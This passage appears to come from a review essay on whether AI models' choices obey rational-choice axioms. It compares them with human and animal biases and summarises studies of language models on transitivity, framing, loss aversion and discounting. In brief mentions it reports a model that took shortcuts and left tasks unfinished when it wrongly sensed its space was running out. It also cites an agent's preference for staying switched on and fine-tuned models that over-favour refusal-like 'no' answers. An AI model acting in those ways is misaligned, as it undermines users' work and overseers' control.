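Some models that researchers had trained on narrow, bad examples were far less consistent. One trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on facts from Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?". In one pair of milder cases, mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency. Training can evidently create this kind of incoherence as well as reduce it.

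A low score on this test doesn't prove that a model is coherent. Most of the questions have answers that companies train their models to give. The models also answered with little or no reasoning, so the test doesn't cover the long tasks on which Hägele and colleagues found the most variation.

### Option order and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster tested the axioms of choice more directly. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and some from 2024, had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

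All 12 models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. Their choices were also close to transitive. When a model's first two choices among three portfolios implied the third, it made the implied choice at least 95% of the time, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so 86% of the time. All the models were risk-averse, but their degree of risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a risk attitude they chose.

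The models did badly on two other tests. In one, both options were the same portfolio, and most models strongly favoured one position, usually the first. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the user gets the same portfolio either way. It would matter if the portfolios differed slightly, because the order could then decide the choice. They removed the effect from their other results by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging, so the high transitivity scores describe a model's averaged preferences, whereas a user who asks once gets a choice based on only one order.

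The other test concerned the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the logistic model, adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. This condition differs from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than the other two and scored each language model from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that the odds changed less. The scores ranged from 0.92 for a small Llama model to 0.12 for Gemma 4.

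A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. If a model chose A over B at odds of 1,000 to 1, that change would still leave A with a probability of over 98%. If the odds were even, it would move A's probability from 50% to either 94% or 6%. The models' rankings were therefore fairly stable where the models had a clear preference, but easy to change where they didn't. People's choices can shift in a similar way. When a shop adds an inferior third product, for example, more people may choose the product it most resembles.

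### Ranking moral wrongs

Moral choices were less orderly. Wasson and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of principles, and each model answered 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation, for 60 sets in all. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the models, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

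They tested three versions of transitivity:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking of the principles agreed with the model's more probable answer in every pair.
- In 8 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, the model also followed that ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities could have come from an agent that picks one of several rankings at random each time and follows it.

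A model can meet either the first or the third condition without meeting the other. Suppose a model always picks X over Y and Y over Z, but picks X over Z only half the time. A single ranking fits its more probable answers, but no mixture of rankings fits all its choice probabilities, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put X above Z.

Passing the first test in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. The 21 pairs can come out in 2^21 ways, about 2.1 million, and only 5,040 of those are consistent with a ranking, so a model that chose at random would pass about once in 400 sets.

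The more troubling result is that swapping the order of the two situations changed the model's ranking, or the way it failed to have one, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at or near the bottom, much like most people's. But the averaged rankings did not match those from the individual sets, so anyone who infers an AI system's values from averages could describe preferences that the system never acts on.

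These models also answered without reasoning first, and nobody has yet shown whether reasoning would make their moral rankings more stable. The portfolio choices were probably more orderly because they involve only two numbers and because Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of order.

### Does the noise carry over to AI?

If human choices vary mainly because nerve cells are imprecise, AI systems do not share that cause. Developers choose how much randomness to use when sampling an AI system's outputs, and can reduce it. But in AI systems, as in people, small differences early in a long task can grow into large ones. AI systems also respond to details that should not matter, such as which option comes first. The resulting variation isn't random, but it looks random to anyone who doesn't know which details affect the choice.

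Pretraining turns some of the disagreement between people into inconsistency within one model. If 60% of the people who write about a question favour one answer and 40% favour another, a model that predicts their text well will give the two answers in about those proportions, even if each writer was consistent. Human framing effects in language models differ from this random variation because they push answers in a predictable direction.

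Several pressures reduce this variation. Later training rewards right answers, larger models give inconsistent answers less often, and users can take a majority vote over repeated attempts or check the results. A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's original post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argued that less coherent systems will struggle to compete in the market, and possibly in training. But developers have reason to keep some randomness, because reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to learn from. Voting also doesn't help with an action that can't be repeated.

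The remaining noise hardly affects predictions about strong preferences. In the logistic model, an agent that prefers staying switched on by 10τ will choose it 99.995% of the time. Noise has more effect on long plans. If a system carries out each step of a 50-step plan correctly 98% of the time, and a single slip ruins the plan, it succeeds only 36% of the time. A system that notices and corrects its slips would do much better.

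## Causes that lie in an evolved body

Biologists and psychologists have traced several human departures from expected utility theory to the fact that an animal can starve, gets hungry and frightened, and has only one life. Biologists assume that natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, so a choice that violates the theory's axioms may still be good for the animal.

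### Rewards that may disappear

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou proposed an explanation of hyperbolic discounting. A delayed reward may never arrive, for example because another animal eats it first or the person who promised it goes bankrupt. If rewards disappear at a known, constant rate λ, the chance that one is still there after a delay *t* is *e*^(−λ*t*). An agent that values rewards in proportion to this chance discounts them exponentially.

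Sozou's agent does not know the rate. It considers low rates more likely than high ones, with a probability density of (1/*k*) × *e*^(−λ/*k*), which has an average of *k*. As Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, averaging the chance of survival over all possible rates gives

∫ (1/*k*) × *e*^(−λ/*k*) × *e*^(−λ*t*) dλ = (1/*k*) / (1/*k* + *t*) = 1 / (1 + *kt*)

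which is the hyperbolic formula.

In the earlier choice between $100 now and $110 next week, with *k* at 0.25 per week, the agent takes the $100 because the $110 has only an 80% chance of still being available after a week. Suppose both payments are ten weeks further off. The choice then matters only if the $100 is still available in week ten, and in that case the rate of loss is probably low. The chance that the $110 lasts one more week is 3.5 / 3.75, or 93%, which makes it worth about $103, so the agent plans to wait.

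This explains the different answers people give today, but not what they do ten weeks later. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that Sozou's model predicts the agent will keep to its plan to wait. If both payments are still on offer after ten weeks, the agent has learned that the rate of loss is probably low. It still gives the $110 a 93% chance of lasting the extra week, so it waits, while people tend to take the $100.

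Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that the uncertainty is about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries contain 100 calories and should ripen in five days, and the blackberries contain 120 and should ripen in ten. Each crop has an 8% chance of ripening on any given day before its due date, and crows may strip the bushes at a constant rate of 0.1 per day. At the start the raspberries are worth 67.9 calories on average and the blackberries 69.5, so the bird chooses the blackberries. After four days with no crows and no ripe fruit, the raspberries are worth 91.0 and the blackberries 83.1. The bird now does better by switching, because much of the blackberries' value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and that chance has shrunk. An animal with the same urge to switch to the earlier reward as its date approaches goes wrong only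 when the dates are fixed, as they are in most experiments.

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's explanation on 31 students in Tokyo. The students made hypothetical choices between 1,000 yen after various delays and smaller sums at once, then estimated how likely they were to actually receive the delayed money. Their estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, as Sozou had assumed, and students whose estimates fell faster discounted more. But how much a student disliked this uncertainty did not significantly predict how much they discounted, and Takahashi and colleagues concluded that caution about the future does not explain discounting. The sample was small, and the test can't rule out that evolution built in the discounting, since people could then be impatient without holding any particular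 belief about the risk.

### Losses that can kill

The usual evolutionary explanation of loss aversion starts with a bird that must survive a cold night on its stored food. Any survival threshold gives a similar pattern of loss aversion.

| Units of food at dusk | Chance of surviving the night |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5% |
| 7 | 15% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 11 | 98% |

For a bird with 10 units, losing one lowers its chance of survival by 15 percentage points, and finding one raises it by only 3. It should refuse to toss a coin for a unit, because the toss would reduce its chance from 95% to 89%. A bird with 7 units should accept, because the same toss would raise its chance from 15% to 22.5%. Rose McDermott, James Fowler and Oleg Smirnov argued in 2008 that selection near a threshold like this could produce the mixture of caution and gambling that prospect theory describes.

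Both birds are maximising expected utility, with survival as the utility, and this first step of the explanation is arithmetic. But their attitude to risk depends on how much food they have, whereas loss aversion in people depends on a reference point that can move with the wording of a question. Loss aversion also appears in well-fed students who stand to lose $10. The explanation therefore needs a second step, which is a guess about history: our ancestors were often close to the threshold, so selection favoured a simple rule of weighing any loss more heavily than an equal gain, and people still follow the rule when nothing vital is at stake.

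Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested the first step in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. The juncos preferred a fixed number of seeds when they were eating enough to meet their needs, and a variable number when they were not. Later experiments on other species have not consistently found this switch.

### Hunger and fear

Bodily needs also affect choices through feelings. In 1996 the economist George Loewenstein described a group of "visceral factors", including hunger, thirst, pain, craving and fear, that can crowd out a person's other goals. Wanting food more when hungry violates no axiom, because a meal really is worth more to a hungry person. The rational-agent model fails when hunger affects a choice to which it isn't relevant. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Those who were hungry when they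 chose picked unhealthy snacks more often, although their hunger that day was little evidence of how hungry they would be a week later.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fearful people tend to make cautious choices and angry people risky ones. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* lists hormone levels, ageing and the results of earlier gambles among the other things that change people's attitude to risk.

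Loewenstein's account offers another explanation for why people change their minds about delayed rewards. A cake on the table causes a craving that the prospect of cake next month does not, and people underestimate when calm how strong the craving will be. This fits Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's finding that people change their plans more over tedious work than over money, since a slightly earlier payment relieves no discomfort.

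### Monkeys with money

If loss aversion evolved long ago, related species should have it too. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught capuchin monkeys to buy food with metal discs. In a first test with three monkeys, the researchers halved the price of apples and reduced the monkeys' budgets to compensate. All the monkeys' choices remained consistent with some utility function, although one monkey spent half its discs on apples both before and after the change, as it would have if it had ignored the price.

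Five monkeys then chose between two traders in each of three experiments. The table shows how many pieces of apple each trader displayed and how many the monkey received.

| First trader | Second trader | Chose first |
|---|---|---|
| Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
| Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
| Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

When a trader gave either one or two pieces, each amount was equally likely. In the first experiment, the monkeys sensibly chose the trader who gave more on average. In the other two, both traders gave the same amount on average, and the monkeys avoided the trader who took food away.

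Chen and colleagues derived loss aversion from the difference between 71% and 79%. In the second experiment, the monkeys could avoid half a chance of a loss and get half a chance of a gain. In the third, they could avoid a certain loss. If the certain loss had the larger effect, then

loss > ½ × loss + ½ × gain

and therefore a loss counts for more than an equal gain. This is a lot to conclude from eight percentage points and five monkeys, particularly as every monkey did the third experiment last and had more practice by then. The preference for traders who added food rather than removing it is better established.

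Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) disputed even that interpretation. After three experiments of their own with monkeys and people, they attributed the earlier results to differences in how long the food took to arrive. Removing a piece of apple from a dish takes time, so the monkeys may have preferred the faster trader.

A later experiment by Chen's co-authors is harder to explain by delay alone. In *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014), capuchins chose between a trader who always gave two pieces and one who gave one or three. When both traders first showed three pieces, the monkeys preferred the risky trader. When both first showed one, they preferred the safe trader, though less strongly. This matches the reflection effect in people. But Silberberg's group found no reflection effect when they put human adults through the same procedure. Paglieri and colleagues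 suggest that the adults may have been bored or embarrassed. Another possibility is that the procedure measures something different from what Kahneman and Tversky's questions measure.

### Are animals more rational than people?

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that many animals satisfy the axioms of rational choice better than people do. The axioms require an agent's preference between two options to stay the same when the context changes, and people notice a great deal of context. In an example he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest refuses the last apple but takes one if there are two. An observer who records only "apple" and "no apple" sees the guest's preference reverse. An animal that does not care about manners takes the apple both times. On this view, people violate the axioms partly because they care about more things than other animals do, such as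 what an act means to others and what sort of person they want to be.

Chen and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from the economist John Kagel and others, who had rats and pigeons divide a limited number of lever presses among different rewards. The animals' choices fitted utility maximisation better than any rival theory. In later experiments with gambles, their choices mostly fitted expected utility theory, with some systematic exceptions.

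However, a rat pressing levers has few opportunities to be inconsistent. Researchers cannot describe the same gamble to it in two ways, and Chen and colleagues note that such simple tasks were unlikely to reveal framing effects. Yet Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported in 2011 that a slime mould, which has no brain, changed its preference between two foods when they added a third, worse one. Stanovich's explanation probably accounts for some human violations, but organisms without manners or ideals can also respond to irrelevant context.

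### How well tested are these explanations?

Paglieri and colleagues write that evolutionary explanations of risk attitudes are often plausible but hard to verify directly, as examples in their review show. Chimpanzees preferred a bowl that held either one or seven pieces of food to a bowl that always held four, while bonobos preferred the bowl with four. Chimpanzees eat mostly fruit, whose supply is unreliable, so selection may have made them tolerant of risk. Lemurs also live in unpredictable habitats, but they avoid risk. The proposed explanation is that a lemur that gambles might starve. Both explanations may be true, but using unpredictable food to explain both gambling and caution requires an independent measure of how close each species comes to starving.

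The design of an experiment can also change an animal's apparent attitude to risk. Rhesus macaques gambled eagerly for sips of juice when choices were about three seconds apart, but were indifferent to risk when they were 90 seconds apart. *The adaptive value of probability distortion and risk-seeking in macaques’ decision-making* (2021) reports that nine macaques' bets on gains and losses were broadly consistent with prospect theory, but adds that few researchers have simulated how such attitudes could evolve. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, also consider the existing work connecting evolutionary fitness to choice inadequate, partly because fitness plays out over more than a lifetime, so no animal can learn from it directly.

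A newer simulation suggests that starvation may not be necessary to produce choices like those in prospect theory. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, simulated populations of 1,000 reinforcement learners that inherited two learning rates, one for better-than-expected results and one for worse-than-expected results. Each learner faced four tasks and, in each, chose 500 times between a safer and a riskier option. The learners could not starve, but after many generations they made choices similar to those in prospect theory when the options were equally good on average. However, if at least one task had rewarded risk-taking, they usually learned more from good surprises than from bad ones, which is almost the reverse of loss aversion.

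### What an AI system has instead

In most reinforcement learning, designers choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its value. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. As Fedus and colleagues explain, this is equivalent to leaving rewards undiscounted in an episode that has a constant 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The discounting is exponential, so it creates no reason to change plans as a reward gets closer. Developers training language models often use no discounting within an answer. As with reward, the discount factor used in training need not carry over to the finished system.

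An artificial agent can still discount hyperbolically. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built an agent from many small learners, each with its own exponential discount factor. When the factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically because, as in Sozou's calculation, the average of many exponential curves falls steeply at first and then flattens. A system that combines parts with different time horizons could therefore reverse its preferences over time, as people do, even if none of its parts would alone.

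Fedus and colleagues built hyperbolic discounting into an agent to see whether it helped. In a simple test world, the agent chose between paths of different lengths. Longer paths ended in larger rewards, but the agent faced an unknown risk of dying on the way. The hyperbolic agent estimated the value of the paths almost perfectly, with an average squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent. But an exponential agent with a well-chosen discount factor still picked the right path. On 19 Atari games, agents that acted on hyperbolic values did no better than agents that learned over the same range of horizons but acted on exponential values. These results show that artificial agents can discount hyperbolically, but not that ordinary training makes them do so.

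But an agent without a body can also be uncertain about the future. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) describes a version of Sozou's argument in which the interest rate is unknown. An AI system that manages investments would have the same reason as a person to discount the distant future at a lower rate. If it updated its beliefs correctly, it would also stick to its plans, as Sozou's agent does.

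The nearest counterpart to starvation is an episode that ends on failure. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the rest of the episode is worth about 100 points. The agent should refuse a bonus of 2 points that carries a 5% risk of ending the episode, because the risk lowers its expected return by about 5 points. An observer who saw only the bonus and the risk might think the agent was timid, although it values every point equally.

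A win-or-lose target can also encourage gambling. AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning, maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. When it was ahead, it gave up points for safety. In the game it lost to Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a series of desperate moves after its estimated chance of winning collapsed. The juncos' switch from caution to gambling follows the same pattern. But neither a risk of death nor a win-or-lose target makes an agent's choices depend on whether someone describes a result as a gain or a loss. Both cases are therefore evidence for caution and gambling near a threshold, not for human loss aversion.

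Training algorithms often measure reward against a reference point, usually an estimate of the average reward. This makes learning less noisy, but in the standard method it does not change the average direction of learning, so it gives losses no extra weight.

AI systems have no metabolism or hormones, and developers can restart a system from the same state repeatedly. They can also run many copies, so the failure of one need not end the others. A limited budget of time, money or text might still act somewhat like hunger. The software company Cognition reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of room for text, even if it had plenty left. This is one company's observation of one model, but it resembles Read and van Leeuwen's finding about hungry office workers, because in both cases an apparent shortage affected choices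 it should not have.

Current AI systems lack hunger, hormones and an evolutionary history of near-starvation. They can share some of the more abstract causes, including uncertain rewards, thresholds and several time horizons in one agent, but whether they do depends on how developers build and train them. Stanovich's explanation also partly applies, because language models respond to a great deal of context.

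Later pressures mostly work against changes of plan and false alarms about shortages, since both reduce reward on long tasks. Developers can also adjust the training or tell a system how much of its budget remains. But if failure ends the episode, training will reinforce caution near a real threshold because that caution earns more reward.

An AI can show a behaviour even if it lacks a bodily cause for it. Arithmetic-GPT, for example, has a human-like scale for probabilities, and a language model can learn loss aversion from text that people wrote.

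## Failures copied from human text and human raters

A language model can pick up human failures from the text it learns to predict in pretraining. It can also pick them up from human raters, because developers later reward the model for answers that raters prefer, and raters sometimes prefer a mistaken answer.

### Prediction and reward

In pretraining, a model pays a penalty of −log(*q*) whenever the next word is one to which it gave probability *q*. Suppose the training text contains many answers to Kahneman and Tversky's first Allais question, and 82% of the writers take the certain 2,400. A model that gives this answer a probability of *q* has an average penalty of

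−0.82 × log(*q*) − 0.18 × log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* is 0.82. This is why a model that predicts text well reproduces the mix of answers among its writers.

Lowering the sampling temperature strengthens this tendency. At a temperature of 1, the model takes the certain sum 82% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the figure to 95%, and at zero the model takes the certain sum every time.

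But human text also includes textbooks that explain why the two popular Allais choices conflict. A model that predicts text well should give the textbook's answer when the prompt resembles a textbook, and a typical person's answer when it resembles a conversation about lottery tickets.

Training on human ratings works differently. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward *r* to each answer so that the logistic formula for noisy choice predicts which one the raters prefer. They then apply reinforcement learning, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the odds of the model giving answer B instead of answer A become

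new odds = old odds × exp((*r*(B) − *r*(A)) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B. The difference in reward is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. If β is 0.1 and the model used to give the two answers equally often, it will now give B 98% of the time. Prediction copies the proportions among people, while reward can turn a small majority into near unanimity.

Raters can pass on a mistake they don't make themselves. Someone who buys lottery tickets may still rate financial advice higher when it recommends the safe option, because that sounds more responsible.

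### Human-like preferences and rational probabilities

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models 16 questions from published experiments. The models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. From each family, they tested a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

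Six of the questions were about preferences and tested for loss aversion, uneven weighting of probabilities, dislike of unknown odds, hyperbolic discounting, different attitudes to gains and losses, and narrow framing, which means judging each gamble separately when only the combined result matters. The other ten were about beliefs and covered errors such as anchoring, overconfidence, ignoring sample size, and the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone.

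The table shows how many questions of each kind the four large models answered in a particular way most of the time.

| Model | Preference questions answered like most people (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models answered belief questions less rationally, but their answers to preference questions were often less human-like. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Across the four families, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer a preference question as people do, and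 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback made the larger models' preferences more humanlike, and that more data and computation helped these models find the right probabilities. But according to their list of models, developers trained all 12 with human feedback, so comparing them can't show what the feedback contributed. The models are also old. Bini and colleagues date GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2022, and the other 11 came out in 2023 and 2024.

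The scoring probably exaggerates how irrational the preferences were. One question repeats Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a certain 500 and an even chance of 1,000, and the matching choice between losses. In each choice the two options are worth the same on average, so a model that values every dollar equally is indifferent and can answer either way without violating an axiom. Bini and colleagues count only the certain option in both versions as rational. Similarly, a model that considers red and green equally likely in both of Ellsberg's urns can always bet on the urn with known proportions without violating an axiom. A better test would make the option the model didn't choose worth slightly more and check whether the model still doesn't choose it.

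The models also had to state their choice before their explanation, so any reasoning they wrote came too late to affect the answer.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example requests with good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from these examples or from pretraining. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own example data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings.

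They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version containing a nudge. For anchoring, the neutral version asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether the percentage should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the nudge moved answers in the direction typical of people.

Each model's 32 scores define a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together. If the example data created the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should lie close to each other. The table shows the average distances between models.

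| Models grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models that started from the same pretrained model had more similar biases, even when their fine-tuning data differed. A clustering algorithm, given only more detailed scores, sorted the models into two groups that separated OLMo from T5 with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. Pretraining therefore appears to be the main source of these biases, although the groups overlap a good deal.

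This doesn't mean that the models copied the biases from people. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, and either could explain why their biases differ. On the certainty effect, which underlies the popular Allais choices, the original fine-tuned versions of T5 and OLMo scored 0.17 and −0.13. Most models kept their family's sign when fine-tuned on the other family's data. OLMo's bias is the opposite of people's, so it can't simply be copied from what most people choose.

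Fine-tuning also made some biases much stronger. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.00 on the certainty effect and T5 scored 0.09. The fine-tuning examples may bring out a tendency that is already in the pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues did not test training on human ratings, which could have a larger effect.

### Adopting a reported preference

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested copying more directly by telling models what people prefer. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the two were worth exactly the same. They also told the models that people had been found to prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

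When the fixed sum was 10, the reported preference swayed 37.5% of the runs, which took the sum in the popular currency but not in the other one. When the sum was 5, 17% still did this, although it meant giving up half the money.

In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference shows only that people like more money, but the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

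The models also picked up loss aversion from research papers. GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.09 when it was given nothing to read. The coefficient rose to 1.79 when the model was given the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which reports an average of 1.96 in people. It was 1.04 when the model was given the abstract of a reanalysis that found a coefficient of only 1.07. However, the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be interpreted as a request to answer as the people in the paper would.

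Bini and colleagues found a similar result that obedience can't explain. They gave their models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three questions about prospect theory, the models gave rational answers 29 percentage points less often than when told only to act as rational investors.

These experiments show that describing a human bias in the prompt can be enough to produce it in a model. Because the prompt supplied the human behaviour, they don't show how much of it models absorb in training. The effect also depends on how the questions are presented. When GPT-4o considered several bets together instead of one at a time, a report of human loss aversion changed its answer only for bets with equal possible gain and loss, where copying people didn't lower its expected winnings.

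### Reasoning models and the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, models satisfied the four axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. To test completeness, the experimenters asked each question with the options in both orders. A model failed if its choice changed or if it called the options incomparable. To test continuity, they had the model choose between a certain $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of the $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model should switch from the certain sum to the gamble only once. To test independence, they mixed the same third outcome into both options and checked whether the model's preference stayed the same.

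The prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximise their monetary gain. High scores on those two tests therefore show that a model can follow a goal and do the arithmetic, but they reveal little about its own preferences.

Other tests did not specify a goal. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, still came close to maximising average payoff. It weighted probabilities with little distortion and showed little loss aversion. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, though the two bets were again equally good if each colour was equally likely.

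Some of Qwen3-4B's remaining oddities were unlike those of people. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect, but Qwen3-4B asked less than it would pay. It also needed less compensation for a longer delay than for a shorter one, though a larger version of the model did not generally make this mistake. The experimenters suggest that training to be helpful makes models name a fair price instead of bargaining for a better one. If so, that training has replaced the endowment effect with its opposite, which also departs from the standard model.

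### Irrelevant context in newer models

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on newly written shopping questions. Each question offered a standard product and a better, more expensive one. A sentence before the question associated the purchase with either pleasure or practical need.

Every model chose the expensive product more often after the sentence about pleasure, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Much of this may be good service, because a shopper who mentions wanting a treat has told the assistant something about what to recommend. The cleanest comparison is between paying with a gift card and paying from a bank account, when the shopper keeps any leftover money either way. Here models chose the expensive product 36% more often, the smallest effect of the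 five kinds of sentence.

The economic theory that Sun and colleagues tested attributes such shifts in people to attention: a pleasurable setting makes them care more about quality and less about price. For ten of the models, the researchers could measure how strongly choices responded to small changes in quality and price. Only 26% of the model-sentence combinations showed both of the predicted changes, compared with the 25% expected if each change were equally likely to go either way. The models' choices moved in the same direction as people's, but apparently for a different reason.

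Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to context. The largest Gemma model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, while the larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the smaller ones. Reasoning before answering did not reduce sensitivity in any of the four Qwen 3 models, and increased it in two. These results are evidence against limited computation as the cause.

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a gap between what models believe and what they choose. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10 and a bad one had a 25% chance. The models weren't told which kind they had, but they saw the stock's result after every choice.

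If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its chance of paying $10 is 0.25 + 0.5*p*, and its average payoff is

10 × (0.25 + 0.5*p*) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5*p*) = 10*p* − 5

so the stock beats the bond only if *p* is above 0.8. After one gain, *p* is 0.75 and the bond is still better. After two gains and no losses, *p* is 0.9 and the stock is better.

Before each choice, the model looked at a picture, such as a happy marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The instructions said the picture was unrelated to the investment. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten grades from most negative to most positive. Each step up made the model 1.7 percentage points more likely to buy the stock, a total of about 15 points from the bottom grade to the top. The model's stated probability that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to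 the correct value.

Even without the pictures, the models' choices still departed from the probabilities they had stated. Telling them to base the choice only on their stated probability did not close this gap. The gap was smaller for the GPT-5 models than for the older ones. All the models had to answer with a single word, "stock" or "bond", so they could not write out the calculation.

The contrast between beliefs and choices is also less sharp than it looks. The probability question normally came after the investment result, but when Zheng asked it immediately after the picture, the picture had a small effect on the stated probabilities too.

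Training text can change a model's choices even when the text doesn't describe similar choices. Zheng fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on invented positive restaurant reviews and another on negative ones. The first copy then chose to buy a stock 51% of the time, and the second 42%. A model can evidently pick up a general tone from text and carry it into unrelated decisions.

### Stronger in models than in people

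People often judge harm caused by an act to be worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas even more than people did. Copying would at most make models as biased as people, so it doesn't fully explain this result.

Most of the models also tended to answer "no", while people did not. A model might advise against an act when the user asked whether to do it, and against refraining when the user asked whether to refrain. Favouring inaction is compatible with expected utility theory if the agent cares about what it does as well as what happens. But advice that changes with the wording violates the theory, because the available acts are the same.

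Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after developers fine-tuned them as chatbots, and concluded that the fine-tuning was the likely source of both biases. This fits the way training on reward turns raters' mild preference for cautious answers into a strong one. But chatbot training also includes example answers and rules about what to refuse, so the raters may not be responsible. The finding doesn't contradict Itzhak and colleagues' result, because developers train models much more deliberately on moral advice than on most of the 32 biases.

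Impatience may be another example. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites work in which models discounted delayed rewards more steeply than people do, though they chose more consistently between gambles.

### Recitation, roles and long tasks

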